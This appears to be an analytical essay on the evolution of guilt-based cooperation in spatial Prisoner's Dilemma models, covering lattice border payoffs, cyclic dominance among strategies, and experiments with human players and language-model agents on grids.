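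The initial mixture contains such groups. With six strategies placed at random, about 50 of the lattice's 1,800 pairs of neighbours consist of two DGCS players, while the expected number of complete 2 by 2 DGCS blocks is only 0.7. At γs = 0.1, DGCS can therefore start growing in many places once the Cs and DGCNs around the Ds are gone. At γs = 0.5, it depends on a few groups that form by chance, which could be one reason it doesn't dominate there.

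This local start probably explains more of DGCS's success than the lower weight on γs does. D and DGCS play a Stag Hunt, and on the lattice a few DGCS neighbours can be enough for DGCS to do better than D.

### Borders where one side exploits the other

Other pairs of strategies are closer to C against D, because one side takes advantage of the other. The straight-border test gives these thresholds for ten rounds:

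| Pair | Well-mixed (risk dominance) | Straight border | Straight border at b = 2, c = 1 | Straight border at b = 4, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCN ahead of D | never | γ < 9(b − 2c)/2 | never | γ < 9 |
| DGCS ahead of DGDN | γ > c + γs/9 | γ > c − b/2 + γs/9 | γ > γs/9 | always, if γs < 9 |
| DGCS ahead of DGDS | γ + γs > c | γ + γs > c − b/2 | γ + γs > 0 | always |
| C ahead of DGCS | γ + γs > c | γ + γs > c − b/2 | γ + γs > 0 | always |

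For any number of rounds, the limit for DGCN against D is (Ω − 1)(b − 2c)/2.

At b = 2, a DGCN on a straight border with D earns 1.8 − 0.4γ, where γ is the guilt cost, and the D opposite earns 1.8. The two tie if γ is zero, as C and D do, and DGCN is behind if γ is any higher. DGCN behaves like a C that starts cooperating a round late and feels guilty about it, so it can't do better against D than C does. At b = 4, DGCN is ahead on a straight border when γ is below 9, but at a corner it is behind whenever γ is above zero.

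DGCN therefore needs other strategies to keep defectors away. Unlike DGCS, it loses no payoff by checking its partner. When no Ds are nearby, it earns 0.4γs more over four matches than a DGCS in the same place. A DGCS that compares itself with such a DGCN copies it 51% of the time at γs = 0.1 and about 60% of the time at γs = 1. This fits the finding that DGCN survives when the social cost isn't negligible.

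It also suggests that the simulations used the preprint's payoffs, not those printed in the 2025 article. At the three social costs where DGCN survives, a DGCN would never earn more than a DGCS with the same neighbours under the printed payoffs, but under the preprint's it does so wherever there are no Ds.

On a straight border between C and DGCS at b = 2, a C player earns 3.8 and a DGCS player earns 3.8 − 0.4(γ + γs). At b = 4, the payoffs are 11.6 and 11.2 − 0.4(γ + γs). C earns more in both cases if guilt reduces DGCS's payoff at all, whereas in the well-mixed population γ + γs had to be larger than c.

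### Where the straight-border test goes wrong

The straight-border test predicts that even at guilt costs close to zero, DGCS should beat the players who feel guilty but keep defecting. In the simulations at b = 2, however, DGCS dominates only from about γ = 1, the threshold given by risk dominance when the social cost is small.

The structure coefficient σ helps to explain the difference. If the factor of 3 in the test is replaced by a general σ, the limit c − b/2 in the table becomes

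c − b(σ − 1)/(σ + 1)

The fraction (σ − 1)/(σ + 1) is the highest c/b at which Cs beat Ds. With the critical value of 0.0211 that Hauert and Szabó measured for the survival of Cs, the limit is 0.96 at b = 2 and 0.92 at b = 4, close to the well-mixed value of 1. The estimate is rough, since the guilt model uses different noise and a single σ is strictly valid only under weak selection. But unlike the straight-border test, it agrees with the simulations at b = 2.

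The test also ignores noise. It counts any lead as a win, whether 0.04 or 4, although players at β = 1 often copy a neighbour that earns slightly less. On a lattice with 900 players, a strategy with a tiny disadvantage can spread far by chance.

Comparing payoffs across a straight border gives the most misleading prediction at b = 4 and high guilt cost γ. With no social cost, a C on the border earns 0.8 more than the DGCS opposite at γ = 1 and 3.6 more at γ = 8, so the DGCS copies the C 69% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second. From these payoffs, we would expect C's hold on the lattice to strengthen as γ rises, but DGCS takes over from C when γ is high.

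Comparing C with DGCS alone can't explain this, whatever the shape of the border between them, because C never feels guilty and so always benefits against DGCS from a higher guilt cost. The reason probably involves D, which exploits C but not DGCS.

### How fair is the comparison with the well-mixed population?

Besides who meets whom, the lattice and the well-mixed population differ in selection strength and size. Payoffs on the lattice are sums, so β = 1 there selects as strongly as β = 4 would in the well-mixed population. The lattice also has 900 players, compared with 100 in the well-mixed population.

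These two differences can be checked for one case by repeating the well-mixed calculation with b = 2, γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.

| Well-mixed population | Time in the DGCS state |
|---|---|
| 100 players, β = 1 (as published) | 51% |
| 100 players, β = 4 | 37% |
| 900 players, β = 1 | 30% |
| 900 players, β = 4 | 19% |

Stronger selection and a larger population both make DGCS less common. Stronger selection helps DGCS replace D, but it helps C replace DGCS even more. In a larger population, a single DGCS is less likely to take over from D. In this case, at least, the mismatch makes the lattice's advantage look smaller than it is.

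It is less clear how Cimpeanu and colleagues produced their well-mixed curves. The article gives a formula for average payoffs, and the diagrams of time spent in each state follow from it. But the data deposit, *Evolutionary advantage of guilt*, lists the file behind the curves among "ensemble runs", which suggests that the curves came from simulations. If so, readers would need the code to find out how the simulations scaled the payoffs.

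A more serious gap is that the description of the lattice simulations doesn't mention mutation, although the data deposit lists a mutation rate among the variables that appear only in the code. Without mutation, a run could reach a state where everyone plays DGCS or everyone plays C, and stay there for the rest of the million steps.

An average over 30 runs would hide whether strategies coexist or one takes over by chance. An average DGCS share of 60% could mean that every run contains a stable mixture with 60% DGCS, or that 18 runs ended with only DGCS and 12 with none. With mutation, the result also depends on the mutation rate, because each new D has a chance to invade the Cs. The data files record the run and step alongside the strategy shares, so readers can check how individual runs ended.

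On the small grid, only 30 players wide, a strategy is more likely to die out by chance. DGCN could disappear from some runs even if it would survive on a larger lattice. Hauert and Szabó used lattices more than 1,000 players wide near their thresholds, partly to keep rare strategies from being lost this way.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also report no simulation of C and D alone on the lattice, although their scale-free network results include a dashed line marking how much cooperation the network sustains without guilt. The missing baseline matters because they attribute the survival of C on the lattice to network reciprocity. Judging by Hauert and Szabó's simulations, Cs would almost certainly die out there against Ds alone. The guilt-prone players must then be sustaining them, even at b = 4, where C dominates.

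The lattice results also can't separate the effect of clusters from the effect of having only four partners. On a network where every player has four randomly chosen neighbours, a DGCS player's imitators would still be its neighbours, but they wouldn't form compact blocks with straight borders. The article has no results for such a network. Scale-free networks can't serve as a substitute because their players have very different numbers of neighbours.

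The values b = 2 and b = 4 are unusual because C and D tie there at straight borders and at corners. Results for b = 3 or b = 5 would show whether the change from a lattice dominated by DGCS to one dominated by C is gradual. Anyone who wants to try this can start from the Julia code, published in May 2025 in a separate deposit also called *Evolutionary advantage of guilt*. The code may need changes to work with current versions of its simulation package. Individual runs can't be reproduced exactly, because the program takes its random seeds from the computer's clock.

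## How clustering changes the cycle of strategies

If D is the reason DGCS takes over from C at b = 4 and high guilt costs, these three strategies have to be considered together. With three, each can lose to one of the others.

In cyclic dominance, X displaces Y, Y displaces Z, and Z displaces X, as in rock-paper-scissors. Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), in *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, review examples from bacteria, marine organisms that overgrow one another, and the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards. They also report that such cycles are common in evolutionary games with three or more strategies, even when the rules don't specify them.

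Strategy shares can rise and fall without a cycle. Under the Fermi rule, players often copy someone who earns less, so the shares of even two strategies wander. In a cycle, one strategy replaces another more easily than the reverse. For instance, at b = 2, γ = 1.5 and no social cost (γs = 0), a lone C takes over a well-mixed population of 100 DGCS players 4.7% of the time, while a lone DGCS takes over a population of Cs 0.04% of the time. A cycle can also run while the overall shares barely change, if different parts of a large lattice are at different stages.

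### Two cycles in the well-mixed population

In the cycle that Cimpeanu and colleagues describe, DGCN replaces DGCS, D replaces DGCN, and DGCS replaces D. The first step depends on the social cost γs, which DGCS incurs but DGCN doesn't. If γs is zero, DGCN can replace DGCS only by drift.

The other cycle goes through C. If γ + γs is larger than c, C displaces DGCS, D displaces C and DGCS displaces D, so both cycles coexist.

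The table shows the two cycles at b = 2, γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1. The chances come from the payoffs in the preprint by Cimpeanu and colleagues and their formula for 100 players.

| Step | Chance that a lone newcomer takes over |
|---|---|
| DGCS to DGCN | 1.6% |
| DGCS to C | 5.7% |
| DGCN to D | 66% |
| C to D | 64% |
| D to DGCS | 2.2% |

Nearly four out of five departures from DGCS go through C. Yet the population spends only 2% of the time in C and 1% in DGCN, according to the diagram in the conference version by Cimpeanu and colleagues. It often passes through these two states, but the next D to appear usually ends them. D lasts longest because it is the hardest state to leave.

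These percentages are shares of time, because mutations are rare and the strategies take turns filling the whole population. On a lattice, D can replace C in one area while DGCS replaces D in another.

### Why the weakest competitor can do well

If all three strategies are present at once, how common should each be? The simplest model gives every pair a fixed rate. Suppose D displaces C at rate 1, DGCS displaces D at rate 0.5, and C displaces DGCS at rate 0.25. Let x, y and z be the shares of C, D and DGCS in a large well-mixed population. They change at these speeds:

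C: x(0.25z − y)

D: y(x − 0.5z)

DGCS: z(0.5y − 0.25x)

All three are zero when z = 4y and x = 2y, which gives 57% DGCS, 29% C and 14% D. Each strategy's share is proportional to the rate at which the strategy it beats displaces the strategy that beats it. DGCS beats D and loses to C, and D displaces C at the highest of the three rates, so DGCS is the most common.

Under the formula, C becomes rarer when it gets better at displacing DGCS, because fewer DGCS players remain to displace D. Doubling the rate at which C displaces DGCS, from 0.25 to 0.5, changes the shares to 50% DGCS, 25% C and 25% D.

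Kei-ichi Tainaka described this kind of paradox in lattice models in the early 1990s. Marcus Frean and Edward Abraham showed in 2001 that the weakest of three cyclic competitors can be the most common. Whether it is depends on the order of the rates. In the first example above, C is the weakest, with 29%, and DGCS is more common. If the rates of DGCS and C are swapped, DGCS is the weakest and still has 57%. In this model, the strategy that beats the weakest is always the least common.

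In a finite population this can decide who survives. Szolnoki and colleagues show a run with 200 players in which A displaces B at rate 2, B displaces C at rate 1 and C displaces A at rate 1.5 (the letters are just labels). The predicted shares are 2/9 for A, 1/3 for B and 4/9 for C. In the run, random fluctuations grew until A and C had died out and only B, the weakest, was left. A, which displaces B, is the rarest of the three and so the most likely to disappear first. Without A, nothing stops B from displacing C. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues named this result in the title of their paper, *The Law of the Weakest*.

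### The same calculation with the guilt payoffs

Fixed rates are a simplification, because in the guilt model the outcome between two strategies depends on which other strategies are present. DGCS cooperates with C from the second round on but keeps defecting against D, so every DGCS player helps C against D. The replicator equation can account for this. The calculation below uses the preprint's payoffs, with γs = 0 and only C, D and DGCS present.

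C and D earn the same when DGCS has a share of

Ωc / [(Ω − 1)b]

With ten rounds and c = 1, C earns more than D when DGCS makes up more than 56% of the population at b = 2, or more than 28% at b = 4. Unconditional cooperators can therefore coexist with defectors even in a well-mixed population, provided that enough guilt-prone players help them and not the defectors.

C and DGCS earn the same when D has a share of

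(γ − c) / [(Ω − 1)c + γ]

D has to be common enough for DGCS's protection to offset its guilt cost, so a higher guilt cost requires more D players. C makes up the rest of the population.

| Guilt cost γ | b = 2: DGCS | b = 2: C | b = 2: D | b = 4: DGCS | b = 4: C | b = 4: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56% | 40% | 5% | 28% | 67% | 5% |
| 4 | 56% | 21% | 23% | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| 8 | 56% | 3% | 41% | 28% | 31% | 41% |

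As in the simple model, a change that favours C against DGCS makes C rarer and D more common. The share of DGCS doesn't depend on its own guilt cost. Raising b from 2 to 4 halves that share, because fewer DGCS players are needed for C to do as well as D.

The other three strategies can't invade these mixtures as long as γ is above c. At γ = 1.5 and b = 2, 87% of all moves in the mixture would be cooperative, compared with about half in the published well-mixed result.

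The mixture isn't stable. A population slightly off these shares circles around them in widening loops. Near the mixture, at b = 2, the swings become about 1.6 times larger with each cycle at γ = 1.5 and 2.2 times larger at γ = 4. Eventually nearly everybody plays C, then D, then DGCS, in the cycle that the rare-mutation method describes.

Szolnoki and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behaviour in well-mixed cycles. Without mutation, when winners first remove losers and then fill the empty places, the swings also widen. If removal and reproduction both happen at rate 1, the mixture is stable when the mutation rate to each of the other types exceeds 1/24, or about 0.04. At lower mutation rates, the shares settle into regular oscillations. In the third kind, winners replace losers directly without mutation, as in the example with fixed rates, and the swings neither grow nor shrink on average.

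That last balance holds only in an infinite population. In a finite one, chance widens the swings until two of the three strategies have died out. This takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the population size, which is on the order of a thousand steps for 900 players. A lattice run in the guilt model lasts a million steps, so if the lattice behaved like a well-mixed population, coexistence without mutation would end long before Cimpeanu and colleagues start averaging.

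### Each step on the lattice

On the lattice, D still displaces C and DGCN, and the guilt-prone strategies still displace D, but the strength of these displacements changes.

In the step from DGCS to DGCN, DGCN's lead is 0.4γs whatever the shape of the border, provided there are no Ds nearby. At γs = 0.1, this lead is so small that copying is almost random.

A small bias in each update still adds up over many updates. If players update one at a time, a single DGCN player takes over a lattice of 900 DGCS players 3.9% of the time at γs = 0.1, about 35 times as often as by chance alone, and 33% of the time at γs = 1. These probabilities are higher than in the well-mixed calculation mainly because the lattice model sums payoffs instead of averaging them.

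But a single neighbouring D reverses the comparison. At b = 2, γ = 4 and γs = 0.1, if a DGCN and a DGCS each have one D and three guilt-prone players who reform as neighbours, the DGCS earns 1.17 more, and a DGCN that compares itself with the DGCS copies it 76% of the time. DGCN can therefore spread inside DGCS clusters, but tends to lose ground to DGCS where both are in contact with Ds. In a well-mixed population, every DGCN meets every D, so it has no such refuge.

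The route through C looks different again. The next table shows how often a player copies the player opposite when the two compare payoffs across a straight border, at γ = 4 and γs = 0.

| Step in the cycle | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A DGCS copies the C opposite | 83% | 88% |
| A C copies the D opposite | 50% | 2% |
| A D copies the DGCS opposite | 82% | 99.9% |

The weakest step in the cycle is D's invasion of C, which can happen only at corners and ragged edges. Clustering slows this step but does not reverse it, since Cs facing only Ds would almost certainly still die out.

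A slower step here has the same effect as a lower rate in the simple model. Suppose D displaces C at rate 0.1 instead of 1, and the other rates stay at 0.5 and 0.25. The shares are then 12% DGCS, 59% C and 29% D. DGCS suffers most, even though nothing about DGCS has changed, because its enemy C now has less to fear. That is roughly what happens to the two cooperative strategies on the lattice when b rises from 2 to 4, where C dominates in place of DGCS. (The simple model also predicts more Ds, which the lattice results don't bear out.)

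DGCS players also help Cs hold their border with Ds. At b = 4, a C with one D neighbour and three DGCS neighbours earns 3 × 2.6 − 1 = 6.8, while the D earns 4 if that C is the only player it can exploit. With four D neighbours, the C would earn −4. At b = 2, the C with three DGCS neighbours earns 1.4 and the D earns 2, but the C copies the D only 65% of the time, compared with 99.8% if all its neighbours are Ds. Szolnoki and colleagues list such cases, where a third party reverses who displaces whom, among the directions for future research.

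Clustering changes the return from D to DGCS most, because this step no longer depends on a mutant succeeding by chance. A region that Ds have just taken over from Cs can border on DGCS territory, and DGCS then spreads into it.

### What the simulations show about the cycle

Cimpeanu and colleagues report "a shift in the cyclic dynamics" on the lattice. They attribute this to unconditional cooperators being better protected against defectors there, especially in runs where no single strategy takes over. This fits the calculations above, in which D's advance into C is the step that weakens.

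The article's evidence for the cycle is indirect. Each simulation ran until it reached "a stationary state or a cyclic pattern", but the article averages the strategies' shares over the last 100,000 steps, which removes the order of events. A run in which C, D and DGCS keep replacing one another in different parts of the grid can have the same average as a run in which a different strategy takes over the whole grid every few thousand steps. The bar charts of which strategies are neighbors don't record the sequence either.

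A series of maps of the lattice or a count of copying events would show whether the strategies cycle. The maps would show whether patches of D move into C with DGCS following behind, but the data deposit, *Evolutionary advantage of guilt*, lists none. For the count, there is a cycle if players change from C to D, from D to DGCS and from DGCS to C far more often than in the opposite direction, even if the shares are constant. Adding this count to the published code should be easy, since the program already determines who copies whom.

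Removing D from the simulation would also test whether the cycle matters. If it does, a lattice with only C and DGCS should end up with C at every guilt cost above c, including the high guilt costs at b = 4 where DGCS dominates in the full model.

### When space keeps three competitors alive

The best-known evidence that space can preserve a cycle comes from bacteria. Some strains of *Escherichia coli* produce a toxin that kills competitors, but they also have to produce an antidote to protect themselves, which slows their growth (Hauert 2005, *Rock-Scissors-Paper games*). A resistant strain makes the antidote but not the toxin, so it outgrows the toxin producers. A sensitive strain makes neither and outgrows the resistant one, but the toxin kills it.

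In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew all three strains together. On undisturbed plates, where bacteria compete with their neighbors, all three survived. In shaken flasks the toxin soon killed off the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers. The cycle stopped there because the sensitive strain, which would have displaced the resistant one, was already gone.

DGCS plays a role similar to the resistant strain's because it can live next to the strategy that destroys C. The analogy is limited, because DGCS players cooperate with each other, whereas resistance in bacteria doesn't make neighbours better off.

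Populations can be separate even if individuals move between them. Szolnoki and colleagues describe an experiment with mice that shared a cage. The bacteria inside each gut were well mixed, yet all three strains persisted because some bacteria migrated from one mouse to another. A strain that has lost in one place can come back because it still exists somewhere else.

Coexistence also depends on how far individuals travel. Mansfield (2006), in *Stability and evolution in rock-paper-scissors ecologies*, found that three species on a lattice could coexist stably only when their offspring settled within a critical distance. Tobias Reichenbach, Mauro Mobilia and Erwin Frey found a similar threshold in 2007 for individuals that move about. With little movement, the three species formed rotating spirals. More movement made the spirals larger, and when they outgrew the lattice, two of the species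 died out.

Players in the guilt model don't move, and they copy only their four neighbours, so they are on the favourable side of both thresholds. Grid size is a bigger concern. According to Szolnoki and colleagues, all stages of a cycle are present at once on a large enough lattice, and the overall shares stay constant. On a smaller lattice, the strategies coexist only temporarily, for a time that depends on population size. A grid 30 players wide may have room for only a few patches, particularly at γ = 1.5, where D's share in the calculated mixture corresponds to about 43 of the 900 players.

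Unequal strength makes coexistence even harder. In simulations of three species on a lattice, the chance that all three survive falls sharply when one is less than about a third as strong as the other two. C's advantage over DGCS is small when γ + γs is only just above c, so the guilt model's cycle is unbalanced in the range where cooperation in well-mixed populations peaks.

Local contact alone may not be enough either. Szolnoki and colleagues report that when some links on a lattice become shortcuts between distant players, the strategies' shares oscillate even in very large populations. With enough shortcuts, the oscillations grow until one strategy takes over. The researchers conclude that the three strategies survive mainly because of their arrangement in space, more than because each player has few contacts. For the guilt model, this suggests that a random network with four neighbours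 per player could produce large swings where the square lattice has steady shares. However, networks whose players have very different numbers of links seem able to stabilise a three-way cycle, which may partly explain why DGCN is so abundant on scale-free networks at b = 4.

### Opting out and punishing

Cycles involving cooperation were known before the guilt model. In one family of games, a third type of player, the loner, refuses to take part and accepts a small fixed payoff, which the partner also gets. If that payoff is between 0 and b − c, cooperators, defectors and loners form a cycle. Loners do better than defectors who meet only each other and get nothing, cooperators who meet each other do better than loners, and defectors do better than the cooperators they exploit.

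György Szabó and Christoph Hauert put loners on lattices in 2002. The loners kept cooperators alive at payoffs where a population of only cooperators and defectors would have ended in universal defection. Loners help cooperators only by outcompeting defectors. DGCS also outcompetes defectors at γ = 1.5, but its players cooperate with each other and with C, so the population can get rid of defectors without passing through a stage in which nobody cooperates.

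Punishment raises a problem closer to that of C and DGCS. Players who cooperate and also give up some payoff to punish defectors are worse off than those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others, whom economists call second-order free riders. In a well-mixed population, these free riders displace the punishers, and defectors then displace the free riders. C likewise benefits when DGCS keeps Ds in check, but bears neither the guilt cost nor the social cost.

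Dirk Helbing and colleagues showed in 2010 how a lattice can solve the problem of cooperators who leave punishment to others. Punishing and non-punishing cooperators formed separate clusters with defectors in between. The punishers gained ground against the defectors while the non-punishers lost it, so the punishers won without having to beat the non-punishers directly.

The same effect could explain why DGCS takes over from C at high guilt costs when b = 4. Where C and DGCS share a border, a higher γ helps C. But as C gains, fewer DGCS players are left to hold back D. The calculated mixture at b = 4 contains 5% D players at γ = 1.5 and 41% at γ = 8. With more D players between them, C and DGCS meet each other less often and face D instead, and only DGCS does well against D.

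Chance extinction on a small grid would push in the same direction. The rarest strategy will probably die out first. If that is D, C can then displace DGCS, and if it is C, DGCS then displaces D. In the calculated mixtures, C is more common than D up to a guilt cost of about 3.9 at b = 2 and 6.7 at b = 4. C should therefore win over a wider range of guilt costs when b is higher and give way to DGCS when the guilt cost is high, and both happen on the lattice. But the calculated thresholds don't match the lattice results, where at b = 2 DGCS dominates from a guilt cost of about 1 and C appears only sometimes.

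Intervening in a cycle can backfire for the same reasons. *Solving polymicrobial puzzles*, a 2023 review of microbial competition, warns that suppressing one bacterium in a mixed infection can allow a competitor it had been holding back to return. In the guilt model, removing some DGCS players from a mixture at b = 2 would first benefit the Ds, although C displaces DGCS.

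## Whether people and AI agents behave as the models assume

Network reciprocity depends on players copying neighbours they see earning more. Researchers have tested this premise by having volunteers play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money on virtual grids and recording their choices. More recently, some have replaced the volunteers with language models and learning programs.

### People on grids

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, placed 400 students in groups of 16 on 4 by 4 grids with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed after every round in the other ten. Results differed surprisingly little between the two setups. The students also changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. Such changes hurt clusters because a player who defects inside one can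 exploit four cooperators. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same decisions. They found that players chose in the same way whether or not their neighbours stayed the same, but differently from the most popular models.

But a 4 by 4 grid leaves little room for clusters. Five of the 16 players have to cooperate before any cooperator has only cooperating neighbours.

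Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, came closer to Nowak and May's simulations, with 169 students on a 13 by 13 grid and eight neighbours each. In every round, each student either cooperated with all eight or defected against all eight. Two cooperators got 7 cents each, a defector got 10 cents from a cooperator, and nobody got anything from a defector. With these payoffs, a cooperator on a straight border would earn 5 × 7 = 35 cents and the defector opposite would earn 3 × 10 = 30, so clusters should grow if people copy their best-paid neighbour. When Grujić and colleagues simulated that rule on the same grid, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the initial state.

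Cooperation among the students started above 50% and settled at a low level after about 25 rounds. In a second phase, with new neighbours every round, it stayed around 20%. In a third phase, on a new fixed grid, it began at 32% and fell to about the same level again.

More than 70% of the students' choices matched what the best-paid neighbour had done, but this doesn't show that they were copying, because with only two actions many choices match by chance. When Grujić and colleagues shuffled the players' positions a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of choices, the matches were about as frequent as before. In a questionnaire after the experiment, no student claimed to have copied the best-paid neighbour.

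Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a much larger version with 1,229 people and the same payoffs. They placed 625 people on a 25 by 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Cooperation followed almost the same curve in both networks, dropping quickly from about 60% to 40% and then drifting towards 30%. Players could see what their neighbours had earned per link, but the largest payoff difference a player saw did not predict that player's next choice.

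Only part of this counts against the copying models. With payoffs scaled so that two cooperators get 1 each, T = 1.43 and S = P = 0. Cooperators survive at that temptation under best-neighbour copying with four neighbours, but under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 they die out above T = 1.037. Noisy copying therefore also predicts that the grid does nothing for cooperation. It is harder to reconcile noisy copying with the 30% who were still cooperating after 50 rounds, and with players who ignored payoffs they could see.

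### What people respond to

Players' own last moves and the number of neighbours who had just cooperated predicted what they would do next. In the third phase of the 13 by 13 experiment, someone who had just cooperated was more than 50% likely to do so again if at least three of the eight neighbours had also cooperated. Someone who had just defected was unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely the more cooperators there were to exploit. Grujić and colleagues call these players "moody" conditional cooperators. They made up 125 of the 169 players in the first phase and 91 in the third. In the third phase, another 69 players always or mostly defected, and only nine always or mostly cooperated.

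Grujić and colleagues interpret this as direct reciprocity, because the response to cooperating neighbours reversed when the neighbours changed every round and players could not reward past cooperation. The models' C and D players have no memory, so they cannot reciprocate in this way.

Before the 1,229-person experiment, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, had already built this behaviour into a simulation of 10,000 players. If f is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, a conditional cooperator cooperates with probability

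0.38 + 0.62f after cooperating

0.15 − 0.10f after defecting

The remaining players cooperate 80% or 20% of the time, whatever their neighbours do. Nobody ever changes type.

Payoffs appear nowhere in this rule, which is why the lattice loses its effect. Cooperators in a cluster still earn more than the defectors outside, but no defector becomes a cooperator for that reason, so the cluster has no way to grow. In a well-mixed population made up only of conditional cooperators, if a share x cooperated in the last round, the share in the next is

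x(0.38 + 0.62x) + (1 − x)(0.15 − 0.10x)

Starting from 60%, cooperation falls to 49%, 38%, 31% and 26% in the next four rounds and settles at 21%. The decline is faster than in the experiments but has the same shape. In the simulations, the final level depended on the mix of types and was the same on a square lattice, a random network and a scale-free network as in a well-mixed population. The network affected only how payoffs were distributed and, slightly, the first few rounds.

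The probabilities come from an experiment with one set of payoffs, so the model can't predict what people would do for other values of b or c. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also limit their conclusion to people. A lattice can still affect cooperation where payoff means offspring, as in biology.

### Evidence on the other side

A more direct way to test copying is to hide what the neighbours earn. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds on nine 4 by 4 grids. Eighty saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and 64 saw only the actions. The payoffs were those of the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, plus one point for each player in every match.

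Cooperation fell from 50% to around 30% within about ten rounds in both groups. The groups' overall levels did not differ significantly, but individual decisions did. When a neighbour had earned much more, players who could see this were more likely to switch to the neighbour's action, and the effect grew with the gap. Grujić and Lenaerts take this as evidence for imitation of the kind the Fermi rule describes, but concede that players might instead have reacted emotionally to earning less.

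Even if people do copy in this way, it doesn't help cooperation. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in both groups, so players who copied higher earners mostly moved towards defection. The lattice models predict the same, since b = 5 is far outside the range where clusters of unconditional cooperators survive under the Fermi rule.

The main evidence that networks do help people cooperate comes from David Rand and colleagues, who in 2014 placed participants on rings with two, four or six neighbours each. The benefit of cooperating (b) was two, four or six times the cost (c). Cooperation lasted when b/c was larger than the number of neighbours, which is the condition theory gives for death-birth updating. In those cases, cooperators also had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did.

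Grujić and Lenaerts compare their experiment with this rule by using a benefit-to-cost ratio that works for any payoffs, (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). In the donation game it equals b/c.

| Experiment | Neighbours | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 8 | 5.7 | about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2012 | 4 | 5.7 | about 30% |
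| Rand and colleagues, 2014 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | lasting if the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020 | 4 | 5 | 30% to 40% |

The 2010 result fits Rand's rule because 5.7 is less than 8, but the two experiments with four neighbours don't. Grujić and Lenaerts had expected 45% to 60% cooperation based on the rule.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Rand's larger groups played about 15 rounds, but cooperation on the 4 by 4 grids had already collapsed by round ten, so the length of the game is probably not the main reason. The shape of the network is a more likely explanation, because on a ring where everyone has two neighbours, the border between cooperators and defectors is a single link and can't become ragged. Another difference is the ratio, which was 6 with two neighbours in one of Rand's successful cases, three times what the rule requires,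 but exceeded the requirement by only 25% and 42% in the two grid experiments. Grujić and Lenaerts also suspect that the ratio has to be well above the number of neighbours.

In all four experiments in the table, players had to choose one action for all their neighbours. A person who wanted to punish one defector had to defect against every other neighbour too, and those neighbours might then defect in return. In the guilt model, players have a separate match with each neighbour, so a DGCS can defect against a neighbouring D and cooperate with everyone else. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well conditional strategies do on a lattice. They also gave people no way to show guilt, so they don't show whether anyone would behave like a DGCS.

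### Players who plan

Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018) point out in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* that copying a richer neighbour can also be a bad idea. In a 2 by 2 block of cooperators on a square lattice with b = 5 and c = 1, each C earns 6, and a D next to the block earns 5. If the D copies its C neighbour, its payoff drops to 1, because only one of its four neighbours cooperates.

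The objection is weaker for guilt-prone players. At b = 2, γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1, a D whose neighbours are all Ds except for one DGCS earns nothing, but would earn 0.44 if it copied the DGCS.

In the model of Dercole and colleagues, players plan ahead instead of copying their neighbours. They choose between always defecting and a cautious kind of cooperation, in which they stop playing with a neighbour who has exploited them and try again some rounds later. From time to time, each player estimates what it would earn with either strategy over the next few rounds and picks the better one, without knowing what its neighbours earn.

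Players who look only one round ahead always defect. Cooperation needs both a horizon of at least two rounds and the option of withdrawing from exploiters. With both, it spreads from any two neighbouring cooperators once b/c exceeds a threshold, which rises with the number of neighbours. For players with an unlimited horizon, cooperating is better if

b/c > 1 + (k/n) × q/(1 − q)

where k is the number of neighbours, n the number of them who cooperate, and q the chance that a persistent defector gets to exploit a persistent cooperator in some distant round. If players reconsider once in a hundred rounds on average, q is about 0.096. With one cooperating neighbour out of four, b/c must then be above 1.42, and with one out of eight, above 1.85. Shorter horizons raise the threshold.

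These numbers are far below the 47 that Hauert and Szabó found for unconditional cooperators under the Fermi rule, so planning players could cooperate at b = 2. This requires their neighbours to stay the same, because withdrawing from someone is useful only if the two would otherwise meet again. The model thus produces a rule like Rand's without any copying, but it makes the demanding assumption that players know how everyone else makes decisions.

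### Language models and learning programs

Few experiments have put AI agents on a true grid. In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the 1,229-person experiment with language models. On the 25 by 25 grid, one model at a time controlled all 625 agents. In each round, every agent received its neighbours' last choices and payoffs and picked "green" or "brown", names meant to make the models less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

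The nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation. Llama 4 came closest to the human average on the grid, and the researchers used it for the rest of the study.

| Average cooperation | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 37% | 29% |
| Grid, neighbours change every round | 29% | 24% |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 41% | 31% |
| Uneven network, neighbours change every round | 32% | 36% |

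The human rows need careful reading because the same people played with changing neighbours only after playing with fixed ones, when they had learned to expect less cooperation. The agents cooperated slightly more on the fixed grid than with changing neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that the agents, like people, show no network reciprocity, since their cooperation levels on the grid and on the uneven network overlap closely.

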